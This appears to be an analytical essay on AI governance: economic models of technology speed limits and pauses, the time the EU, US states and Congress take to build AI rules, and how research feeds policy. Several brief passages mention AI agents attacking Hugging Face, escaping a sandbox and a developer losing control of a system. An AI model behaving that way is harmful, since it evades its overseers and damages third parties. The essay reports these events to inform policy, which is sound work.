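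Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning by use and by waiting in the same model, and replace the single limit with an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date, a company may raise the technology to a certain level without charge but may not go beyond it. The level can stand for how far the company has deployed a technology or how far it has developed it, so the cap could apply inside a laboratory. In setting each cap, the regulator asks how far it would go itself if it controlled the technology and knew only what it knows now. As new evidence comes in, it revises later caps. (An if-then commitment also ties limits to evidence, but usually to one stated condition.)

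Their argument that this gives the best worst-case guarantee has two steps. The first shows that no rule can guarantee more. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case the regulator can do no better than the result it expects from choosing the path on its own.

The second step shows that the speed limit never does worse than this. If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If the company goes more slowly, it must be because delay serves its own interests. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company either bears less than its share of the harm or takes more than its share of the gains, so a delay that benefits the company also benefits society.

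They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, of the rules with the best guarantee, this is the only one that a regulator would never later want to replace with a plainly better one. This is useful because companies have less reason to obey a cap they expect the government to abandon.

The second step fails if the company is more cautious than society. For example, a vaccine maker that receives only a small part of the benefit may move too slowly, and a cap cannot speed it up. The guarantee also applies to the worst case, so another rule might do better in the cases a regulator thinks likely.

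Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. In the June 2, 2026 version of their paper, they judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments had been premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. That version appeared less than six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

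### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline together

People who want to slow AI development often promise both to keep the risk below some level and to avoid falling too far behind a rival. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can keep both promises. (Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, is a different economist from Joshua Gans.) In his model, an AI company divides its computing power among paying customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. Safety research reduces the danger from all later models, but nobody knows by how much.

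Gan takes his main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. The chance of permanently losing control of AI along the way is 75% at that speed. The regulator will accept up to 12 months of delay, so the company has at most 30 months.

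The final model, without any safety research, would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the regulator's ceiling allows. The company therefore needs at least

T = ln(57) / (a × 0.236)

months of safety research. The figure 0.236 is the fastest monthly learning possible when all computing power goes to safety, on Gan's estimate of how productive this research is. The number a adjusts that estimate, so a = 0.5 means that the research is half as productive. At a = 1, the company needs about 17 months. If a is below 0.57, it needs more than 30, and no rule of any kind can keep both promises.

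Gan then describes a policy that works if a is at least 0.69. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company can develop at the original speed with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety. Even at a = 0.69, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. However, the company would have to turn away every customer for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine a company doing that voluntarily.

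A pause is not always helpful in this model. Another month of delay reduces total risk only if

m × A > w,

where m is the fraction by which a month's research cuts later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger from keeping the current model running for that month. A pause is most valuable at the start. After about month 16 of the 18, a pause with the usual amount of safety research increases the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the journey remains. If safety research achieves nothing, every pause increases the risk.

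If safety research triples in productivity as models improve and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start a one-year pause shifts to around month 9. Whether to pause early or late therefore depends on how well research on weak models protects people from strong ones, and there is little evidence about that yet.

The 75% figure is a judgment that many researchers would dispute. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%. Lowering the 75% figure does not change the values of a above, because Gan sets the ceiling in proportion to the danger. But the policy then achieves less at the same cost to customers.

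Developers could also take computing power for safety research from customers and leave capability research alone. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that, in the same scenario, this cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any model.

### What society stands to gain or lose

Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in units of output, so a unit of damage cancels one unit of consumption however rich people are. Extinction may be different. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies AI that raises growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, his conclusions depend crucially on how averse people are to risk and on whether the well-being that consumption can bring has an upper limit.

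As a simplified example, suppose that people already have 90% of the greatest well-being that consumption could give them. Even for infinite wealth, they should accept an extinction risk of at most 10%, because a higher risk would reduce their expected well-being below 90%. If well-being instead rises with wealth without limit, enough growth can justify almost any risk. Economists cannot determine whether well-being has a limit by studying AI.

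Longer lives change the calculation more than greater wealth does. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) quotes Bostrom's reply to the warning that if anyone builds such a system, everyone will die: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies." Bostrom counts only people alive now. He assumes that someone who no longer aged would live about 1,400 years, according to the LessWrong post *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

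On these assumptions, a person with 40 years left would gain life expectancy from superintelligence even if the chance of catastrophe were 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. Delay can still be worthwhile if it makes the system safer. If 1% of living people die each year and the current risk of catastrophe is 20%, another year's delay helps people now alive only if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom finds that it is often best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

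The conclusion depends heavily on whose lives count. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will think extinction far worse than a delay that deprives some living people of their chance at a longer life, and will accept a much longer wait. Bostrom's late pause also requires a developer to keep a finished system under control, which OpenAI failed to do in July with a much weaker one. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom calls the support for acceleration in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

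Delaying superintelligent AI can also raise the risk of extinction from other causes. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that such AI could reduce most other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so postponing it leaves people exposed to them for longer. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the other risks combined, and to increase it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

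### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, who argued that the Collingridge dilemma restates the pacing problem, is best known for defending *permissionless innovation*. On this view, people should be free to try new technologies without asking permission, and governments should deal with problems when they appear. In the terms used here, Thierer would allow first unless there is a very strong reason not to.

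Gans's model supports this view. If people learn about a technology's harms mainly by using it, and can withdraw it if it proves harmful, restricting it first loses benefits and delays the discovery of the harm. Even the prospect of regulation can discourage invention, and people don't notice treatments that were never invented as they do accidents. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible.

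The models also assume that the regulator's beliefs about the danger are reasonable. Suppose that the true chance of harm in the two-period example is 5%, but an anxious regulator believes it is 30%. Even after a clean laboratory test, the regulator would put the chance at about 18% and would never allow the technology. If society could not withdraw AI once it was in use, it would lose 1.33 from this mistake. It would lose 1.52 if a complacent regulator believed the chance was 5% when it was really 30%. The two losses are similar, so too much caution can do about as much harm as too little. Early rules have also sometimes missed their target. *AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, calls steering AI "both incredibly difficult and risky".

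The argument is much weaker for irreversible harm. In the two-period example, allowing first is the worse policy once the chance of being unable to withdraw the technology passes 28%. That chance is probably far lower for most uses of AI, such as a bank's chatbot. Thierer's default seems right for those uses, but it seems wrong for publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because nobody can get the copies back. Anyone who defends permissionless innovation for AI in general has to argue that such cases are very rare, or that rules would not prevent them.

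### What the models leave out

In the models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans, a single planner acts for the whole of society, and there are no other countries. A country that restricts AI while its rivals go ahead may lose the benefits and suffer the harm anyway, since a pathogen or a computer attack can cross borders. Li Gan includes a rival only as a deadline. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A real rival would react. It might also slow down, giving the leader more time, or it might see an opportunity and speed up.

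The planner in these models also wants what is best for society. Real regulators may come to serve the industry they oversee, a problem economists call regulatory capture. A large company might persuade a regulator to set a speed limit just above the speed it already plans, or to charge a fee that only large companies can afford. Gans raises the risk of capture when discussing a proposal for governments to license private companies as regulators, but none of the formal results includes it.

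The models also assume that a regulator can act as soon as it learns something. In the two-period example, allowing first is worth 0.52 only because society withdraws a harmful technology at the start of the second period. If the regulator needs a fraction f of that period to act, the harm continues in the meantime, and the value falls to 0.52 − 0.9f. Restricting first becomes better once f exceeds about 28%. If each period lasts five years, the regulator has about 17 months to notice the harm, agree on a rule and enforce it. A slower regulator does better by restricting first, even though the harm is reversible in principle.

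But restricting first requires a regulator that already has the power to restrict. A government without such a regulator allows the technology by default, and if creating one takes the whole second period, the expected result is −0.38, the same as in the irreversible case.

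## How long it takes to build a working regime

Since 2021 the European Union, several American states and the US Congress have tried to write rules for AI, and their attempts give some evidence of how long governments take to set up an AI regulator. Nobody designed these rules specifically for transformative AI, but several cover the companies most likely to build it.

### The stages of lead time

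Before anyone drafts a law, politicians have to accept that a problem needs one. In the EU, this *agenda* stage led to a white paper on AI, which the European Commission published for consultation in February 2020 (National Law Review, *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). *Drafting* lasted until April 21, 2021, when the Commission formally proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act (eucrim, *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*). During *passage*, legislators amend the text and vote on it.

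After a law passes, companies usually need *standards and guidance*. A statute might require a system to be accurate, but an engineer has to know what to measure and how accurate the system must be. *Staffing* means finding people and money for the body that will enforce the law. *First enforcement* is when that body first uses its powers against a company.

Some of these stages have to follow one another. A parliament can't vote on a text that nobody has drafted, and an inspector can't demand documents before the law that grants the power is in force. Standards and staffing are more flexible. Engineers can start writing standards during the parliamentary debate, and a ministry can hire specialists before it knows exactly what they will enforce. Counting in months from the first proposal,

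lead time = max(P, s + S, h + H) + E.

P is the month the law comes into force. Work on standards starts in month s and takes S months, and hiring starts in month h and takes H months. E is the time the regulator then needs to start using its powers.

Suppose that P is 36 months, S is 30, H is 18 and E is 6. If standards and hiring both wait for the law, the lead time is 72 months. Starting the standards in month 12 finishes them 24 months earlier but cuts the lead time by only 12 months, to 60, because hiring still isn't finished until month 54. If hiring also starts in month 12, the lead time falls to 48 months. A government that speeds up one stage may therefore gain less than it expects.

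Starting early also has a drawback, since people have to work from a text that may still change. In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce AI standards by April 2025. The standards were still late in 2026, which helped delay part of the Act.

### Dates and durations

The table measures each rule from its first formal proposal, because the start of the agenda stage is hard to date. This slightly understates how long every case took. Counting from the white paper, for example, would add 14 months to the European figures.

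| Rule | First formal proposal | Became law | Main duties apply | Time from proposal to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 21, 2021 | August 1, 2024 | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) | 4 years 3 months (5 years 3 months to fines) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 21, 2021 | August 1, 2024 | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
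| EU AI Act, high-risk products | April 21, 2021 | August 1, 2024 | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) | 7 years 3 months |
| California, SB 1047 and then SB 53 | February 2024 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 1, 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Illinois, SB 315 | – | By September 2026 | Audits from 2028 | At least 1 year 3 months from law to audits |
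| Colorado, AI Act of 2024 | April 2024 | May 2024 | Never (replaced May 14, 2026) | – |
| US Senate, S. 3312 | November 15, 2023 | Not passed | – | No law after 3 years |
| US House, FRONTIER Act | July 23, 2026 | Not passed | One year after enactment | No law after 4 months |

The AI Act has three rows because its parts apply from different dates. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and some kinds of biometric identification, while high-risk products include medical devices in which AI performs a safety function. The original dates come from Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), and the new ones come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed them.

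California needed two attempts to pass a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that drew on an expert report he had commissioned. SB 53 took effect about a year after its introduction in January 2025, but counting from SB 1047 is fairer because the politicians who passed SB 53 had learned from the earlier bill.

### From signature to enforcement

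Most of these rules were signed well before anyone could enforce them. New York allowed a year between signature and effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began a year after the Act came into force, and the Commission's power to fine companies that broke them began a year after that. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* applies the chapter on these models from August 2025, except for the article on fines, which follows the general date of August 2026.

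The high-risk rules are the slowest case. The European Union said it postponed them because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities. Either problem alone could have held the rules up. The law postponing them passed quickly. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the Commission's proposal to November 19, 2025, and the law came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the postponed duties would have begun. So European legislators can finish a law in about eight months when a deadline is close, although giving companies more time is presumably easier to agree on than giving them new duties.

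The high-risk rules will not cover every system when they begin to apply on the new dates. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. Older systems made for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply, more than nine years after the original proposal.

The same amending law also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. This rule takes effect much faster, on December 2, 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the wider law. A ban like this needs no new technical standards or network of approved testers. California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and an existing official, the state attorney general, enforces it. It took effect three months after Newsom signed it. Illinois requires independent audits, which need auditors who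 understand the most advanced models, and has allowed until 2028 for them to begin. These few cases suggest that how long a law takes to go into effect after passage depends mainly on how many new institutions it needs.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill on catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations. One set would specify what developers' safety plans must contain. Within a year of enactment, large developers would have to publish these plans and hire outside auditors to check that they were following them. If Congress passed the bill on July 1, 2027, the regulations would be due in late December and the plans by July 2028. That would be almost two years after the bill's introduction, about as long as California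 took.

However, the timetable depends on a new office hiring staff, publishing draft regulations, considering public comments and issuing final versions within six months. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the office in a single line of its definitions. If the regulations were more than six months late, developers would have to publish their plans before they knew the minimum requirements.

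The largest developers would also need an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the government to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. No organisation could get a licence until the licensing regulations existed, and the Under Secretary would then have to examine each applicant's methods and its independence from the industry.

Some bills would leave even the basic design of a regime until after they pass. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes one that would put the testing of advanced AI under the Department of Energy. The department would have 360 days after enactment to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which would presumably have to legislate again.

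None of these dates marks a regulator's first real use of its powers. The nearest European precedent is the Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces. Its duties on the largest online platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission imposed its first fine, on X, in December 2025. If the AI rules took as long, the first fine on the developer of a general-purpose model would come in late 2028, more than seven years after the original proposal. This is only one precedent, and platforms raise different questions from AI models. Companies may also comply before anyone is fined because they expect enforcement, so a working regime probably takes less time to build than the date of the first fine suggests, though clearly more than the date of signature suggests.

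### States and Congress

Congress has had longer than California or New York and has produced no comparable law. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3312, a bill on AI accountability, in November 2023. A committee took 13 months to send it to the full Senate, according to the U.S. Senate's *To provide a framework for artificial intelligence innovation and accountability* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. In September 2026 its sponsors were revising it for another attempt, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

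The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so the two sponsors split it up. The parts that went to the House Science Committee cleared it in July, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the whole House. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

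By December 1, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She had released a summary on November 19 but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the timing of any law uncertain.

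States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about 12%, according to a count by the tech trade group CCIA reported by Broadband Breakfast. With so many attempts, a few states were likely to move fast, so their speed doesn't show that states in general are quick, and comparing the fastest of them with a single Congress exaggerates the difference. An estimate of how long a typical proposal takes has to include the bills that failed.

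Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much like SB 53. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House wrote to oppose it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back next session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Even a signed law may never take effect. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 and later moved the starting date to June 30, 2026. Six weeks before that date, the governor signed a replacement that the privacy group EPIC considers much weaker (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

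The successful cases suggest how long a new rule might take if all goes well. A rule first proposed in January 2027 would apply from about November 2028 if it moved as fast as New York's. At the pace of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, regulators could impose fines from April 2032, and at the pace of its rules for high-risk products, the duties would begin in April 2034. A state law like New York's would mostly require developers to publish documents. For anyone who thinks transformative AI needs licensing or safety approval before deployment, the slower EU timelines are probably the better guide, and it is unclear whether they leave enough time.

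### The models that the first draft left out

The *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (EU Monitor, 2021), which accompanied the Commission's 2021 proposal, describes AI as "a fast evolving family of technologies". The proposal mostly sorted AI systems by their intended use. For instance, it classed a tool for choosing between job applicants as high-risk, but not a spam filter. This made little sense for a model that can do both, and the draft had no separate rules for such models.

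The original text of the Act lacked provisions on general-purpose AI, the part that matters most for advanced AI. European governments had begun to discuss this gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Council of the EU, which represents them, included general-purpose AI in its negotiating position that December, and the European Parliament added its own provisions six months later. The power to fine took effect 3 years and 8 months after the Council's position.

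The AI Act's early drafters were partly aiming at the wrong target, but their unfinished bill gave legislators somewhere to put the rules for general-purpose AI. If the Commission had started a separate law in December 2022 and it had taken as long as the AI Act, it would have come into force in about March 2026. The general-purpose rules came into force in August 2024, 19 months sooner. An early proposal can evidently save time even when its drafters miss the most important development, as long as the text can still be changed when they notice. Correcting it after passage is harder because that requires a new law.

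### Faster routes and what they give up

An *executive order* is an instruction from the president to the government's own agencies, and it can take effect the day the president signs it. It can draw on existing law but cannot create powers that Congress has never granted, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. In October 2023, President Biden used one to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. No statute had been written for such models, so he relied on an older law about defence production. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months later.

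The same limits apply to orders that try to remove rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order didn't repeal any of those laws, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no authority to do so.

*Voluntary agreements* can be almost as quick as orders. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Almost a month later, the Commerce Department said that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let its AI centre evaluate their models before public release, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. A new executive order in early June also relied on voluntary review. No legislature could have arranged testing that quickly. But a company can withdraw from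 such an agreement when it becomes inconvenient, and a company that never joined is not bound by it. A review before public release would also have missed the prototype that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

*Codes of practice* are a compromise between a promise and a law. The AI Act states the duties of companies that make general-purpose models in broad terms, and the EU's code explains in detail how to meet them. Independent experts began work on the code in September 2024 with contributions from hundreds of organisations, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Nine months is fast for a document of this kind, although it missed the Act's deadline of May 2. Signing is voluntary. The European Union calls the legal effect of such codes "limited" because following one does not create a presumption that a company has obeyed the law, but a company can still rely on an approved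 code to show that it has met its duties. The code gets its force from the Act, which took more than three years to pass, so it shortens the standards stage but not the others.

A statute can also let officials act quickly. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if a company used the model only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. This power would have more force than a voluntary agreement, and a future president could not abolish it by executive order, though a Secretary could decline to use it. Congress would have to pass the law first, and the Secretary would need staff who could recognise the danger.

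### Rules that cross borders

An international regime would probably take longer than most of these cases did. A treaty usually binds only the countries that accept it, so a reluctant country can stay out or hold up the negotiations until the others weaken the text. After countries sign it, enough of them must ratify it before it takes effect, and many must then pass their own laws to carry it out. If the treaty includes inspections, someone also has to recruit inspectors whom rival governments will admit.

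Arms control treaties are a rough guide to how long an AI regime could take to build. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, and it came into force in April 1997, over four years after it opened for signature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it and several have refused.

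The AI Act covers 27 countries, but the EU had advantages that a global regime would lack. Its members can outvote one another, they share a parliament and a court, and they already had a common system of product standards and testing to build on. Even so, some national governments were slow to set up their own authorities, which contributed to the delay to the high-risk rules. A global regime would depend on many more governments to do the same work.

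Governments can sometimes agree on a treaty quickly. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although their diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958. The treaty came into force in October 1963. Only a few countries needed to agree, which might also be true of the most advanced AI. The three governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad. Each could detect the banned explosions with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Another country would find it much harder to tell from a distance what an AI model was doing, because a company can train or run one inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

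## How research reaches decisions, and how fast

Lead time begins when a rule is first seriously proposed. The person who works out what to propose is seldom the one who decides. A governor who signs a bill, a chief executive who approves a company policy, or a diplomat who accepts a clause is unlikely to have read much of the literature on AI governance.

### Assets and decisions

In Dafoe's two-stage model, research first produces assets, which somebody later uses, perhaps many years later, to make a better decision. The assets he lists include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

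People disagree about which assets matter most. Dafoe describes a *product model*, in which research is worth funding mainly because it yields written answers to specific questions. This model suits applied work on a well-defined problem, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine, but Dafoe thinks it suits AI governance badly. In his *field-building model*, most of the value lies in people. Researchers become more competent as they work, experts arrive from other disciplines, senior staff train junior ones and help them find jobs, and thoughtful people gain authority.

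He prefers this model because the important decisions will depend on details that nobody can know in advance. He predicts that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail, but that people who have tried to write one will understand the problem better when a government asks for a plan. He points out that H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But nobody could have foreseen the personalities and bargains that shaped the failed attempt at international control after 1945.

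Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product. For technical AI safety research, he puts the written product's share higher, though still below half. He gives no method for reaching these figures, and he directed a research centre in the field at the time, so he was partly describing the value of his own organisation's work. The estimate would be hard to check because the same project usually produces both a paper and a better-informed researcher, whose authority rests partly on the paper. Dafoe accepts this and says it may still be best to concentrate on producing good papers.

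If the estimate is roughly right, faster writing has limited value by itself. Suppose a research programme is worth 100 units, 20 from its papers and 80 from its other assets. Doubling the value of every paper, perhaps by publishing sooner, would raise the total to 120. Making the other assets 25% more valuable would do the same. A change that doubled the value of the papers but cut that of the other assets by a quarter would leave the total at 100.

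Papers probably account for a larger share of research's impact now than when Dafoe wrote in 2020. He says in a footnote that the product model fits better as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent and needs a written solution, the extreme case being the drafting of a constitution for an important new institution. Hardly any legislatures were then considering rules for the most advanced AI. Several have since debated bills on it, and the people drafting them need definitions, thresholds and inspection procedures.

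Decisions about AI governance draw on all three kinds of research that Matthijs Maas distinguishes in *Advanced AI Governance*: *problem-clarifying* work on the dangers and the obstacles to governing them, *option-identifying* work on who could act and with what powers, and *prescriptive* work that makes concrete proposals. For example, a proposal to license large AI models needs problem-clarifying work to give some reason to think that large models are dangerous, and option-identifying work to find an agency that could refuse a licence.

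### From company policies to law

In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and 20 co-authors published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. They proposed that AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as skill in cyberattacks, and use the results to decide whether to continue training a model or release it. Over the next year, several companies published *safety frameworks*, documents that state which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The idea became a legal duty in California less than three years after the paper.

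| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues publish their paper. |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind from a leading developer. |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework. |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks of their own. |
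| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice includes a safety framework as a way for developers of the most capable models to meet their duties under the AI Act. |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53. |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect, and the largest developers must publish a framework and follow it. |

The process took two years and seven months, and the frameworks were voluntary for most of that time. This probably made the law easier to pass. Legislators could read existing frameworks and see that companies were able to write them. A company that had already published one had little to lose from a law requiring it, and might welcome one that bound its rivals. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

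But California adopted only part of the idea. Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to influence whether a company trained or released a model. SB 53 requires a large developer to say how it will judge whether a model is too dangerous, but the developer sets the thresholds and chooses how to respond. No official can refuse permission for a release. Publication also does not guarantee compliance. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law when it released Grok 4.5.

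The careers of the paper's authors, who included Dafoe himself, fit his field-building model well. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI safety institute, and Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the British one. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung helped lead groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. People who had thought about testing in early 2023 were therefore soon able to advise governments on it. This doesn't show that the paper caused the laws. The same people might have held similar views and posts without writing it, and the companies had their own reasons for wanting to look responsible.

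### What California took from its experts

California is a more direct test because its governor asked for the research. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise the state on the most advanced AI models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group. They released a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17.

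They did not endorse any bill. SB 53 was then only a short bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. About three weeks after the final version came out, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments that drew on it.

| What the experts recommended | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Developers should publish more about their safety and security practices and their testing | The largest developers must publish safety frameworks, and developers must publish a report with each new advanced model. |
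| Government should collect reports of harmful incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Members of the public can also send reports. |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | It protects them, but only employees whose work concerns the most serious safety risks. |
| Thresholds should suit the purpose of each rule and should not depend on computing power alone | The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. |
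| Outside evaluators should have access to models and legal protection when they test them | Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law gives evaluators no special protection. |
| Developers should disclose how they acquire their training data | The law has no such requirement. |

The match is close, and the law's opening findings cite the expert group, but most of these ideas were not new. SB 1047 had already included published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent audits. It also exposed developers to lawsuits over serious harm, a provision the industry had fought hard.

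The experts' main contribution was probably their authority. The governor, who had rejected one bill, could sign another because advisers he had chosen supported its central ideas. In Dafoe's terms, their credibility was as useful as their written answers. Their credibility had limits, though. They had also recommended outside evaluation, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

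The timing also helped. The final version appeared about three months before the legislature finished its work for the year. If it had come out four months later, Wiener would have had to pass his bill without it or wait until 2026.

### When to do the research

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work people should do early and which they should leave until later. In his answer, *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, published with the Global Priorities Project, he weighs one reason to wait against four reasons to begin.

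The reason to wait is that people see distant problems badly, which Ord calls *nearsightedness*. Someone might spend ten years on one method of making AI safe and then discover that the danger lay elsewhere, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that new tools had made it easy. Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

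*Course setting* means finding out whether people are working on the right thing, and a change of direction saves more effort the sooner it comes. *Self-improvement* covers education, political influence and better-run organisations, which people can use for longer if they acquire them early. *Growth* means using today's labour to obtain more labour later. Ord thinks that an hour spent recruiting supporters at the beginning could well produce a hundred hours of work. The last reason, *serial depth*, applies to work whose stages must be done in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least certain about this reason because the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most.

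He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or win it academic respect. One reader replied that a movement needs some real research to gather around, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it.

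This advice was based on the assumption that decades remained. Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2050, so he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, and many researchers now think transformative AI could arrive much sooner than the survey suggested.

If only a few years remain, growing the field helps much less. A field that grows by 20% a year becomes about 240 times as large in 30 years, if nothing limits it, but only 2.5 times as large in five. Training also has less time to produce results. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 will probably finish in 2031 or later, so a ministry that needs expertise by 2029 would do better to borrow an experienced nuclear inspector or aviation regulator and teach that person about AI.

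Nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing a distant problem clearly, becomes a weaker reason to wait as the problem gets closer. In 2014, researchers could only imagine the systems that might cause harm. They can now test agents that have already broken out of a sandbox and read the bills they hope to improve.

Serial depth matters far more. The last date for starting the research behind a rule is

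latest start = arrival date − lead time − time the research takes.

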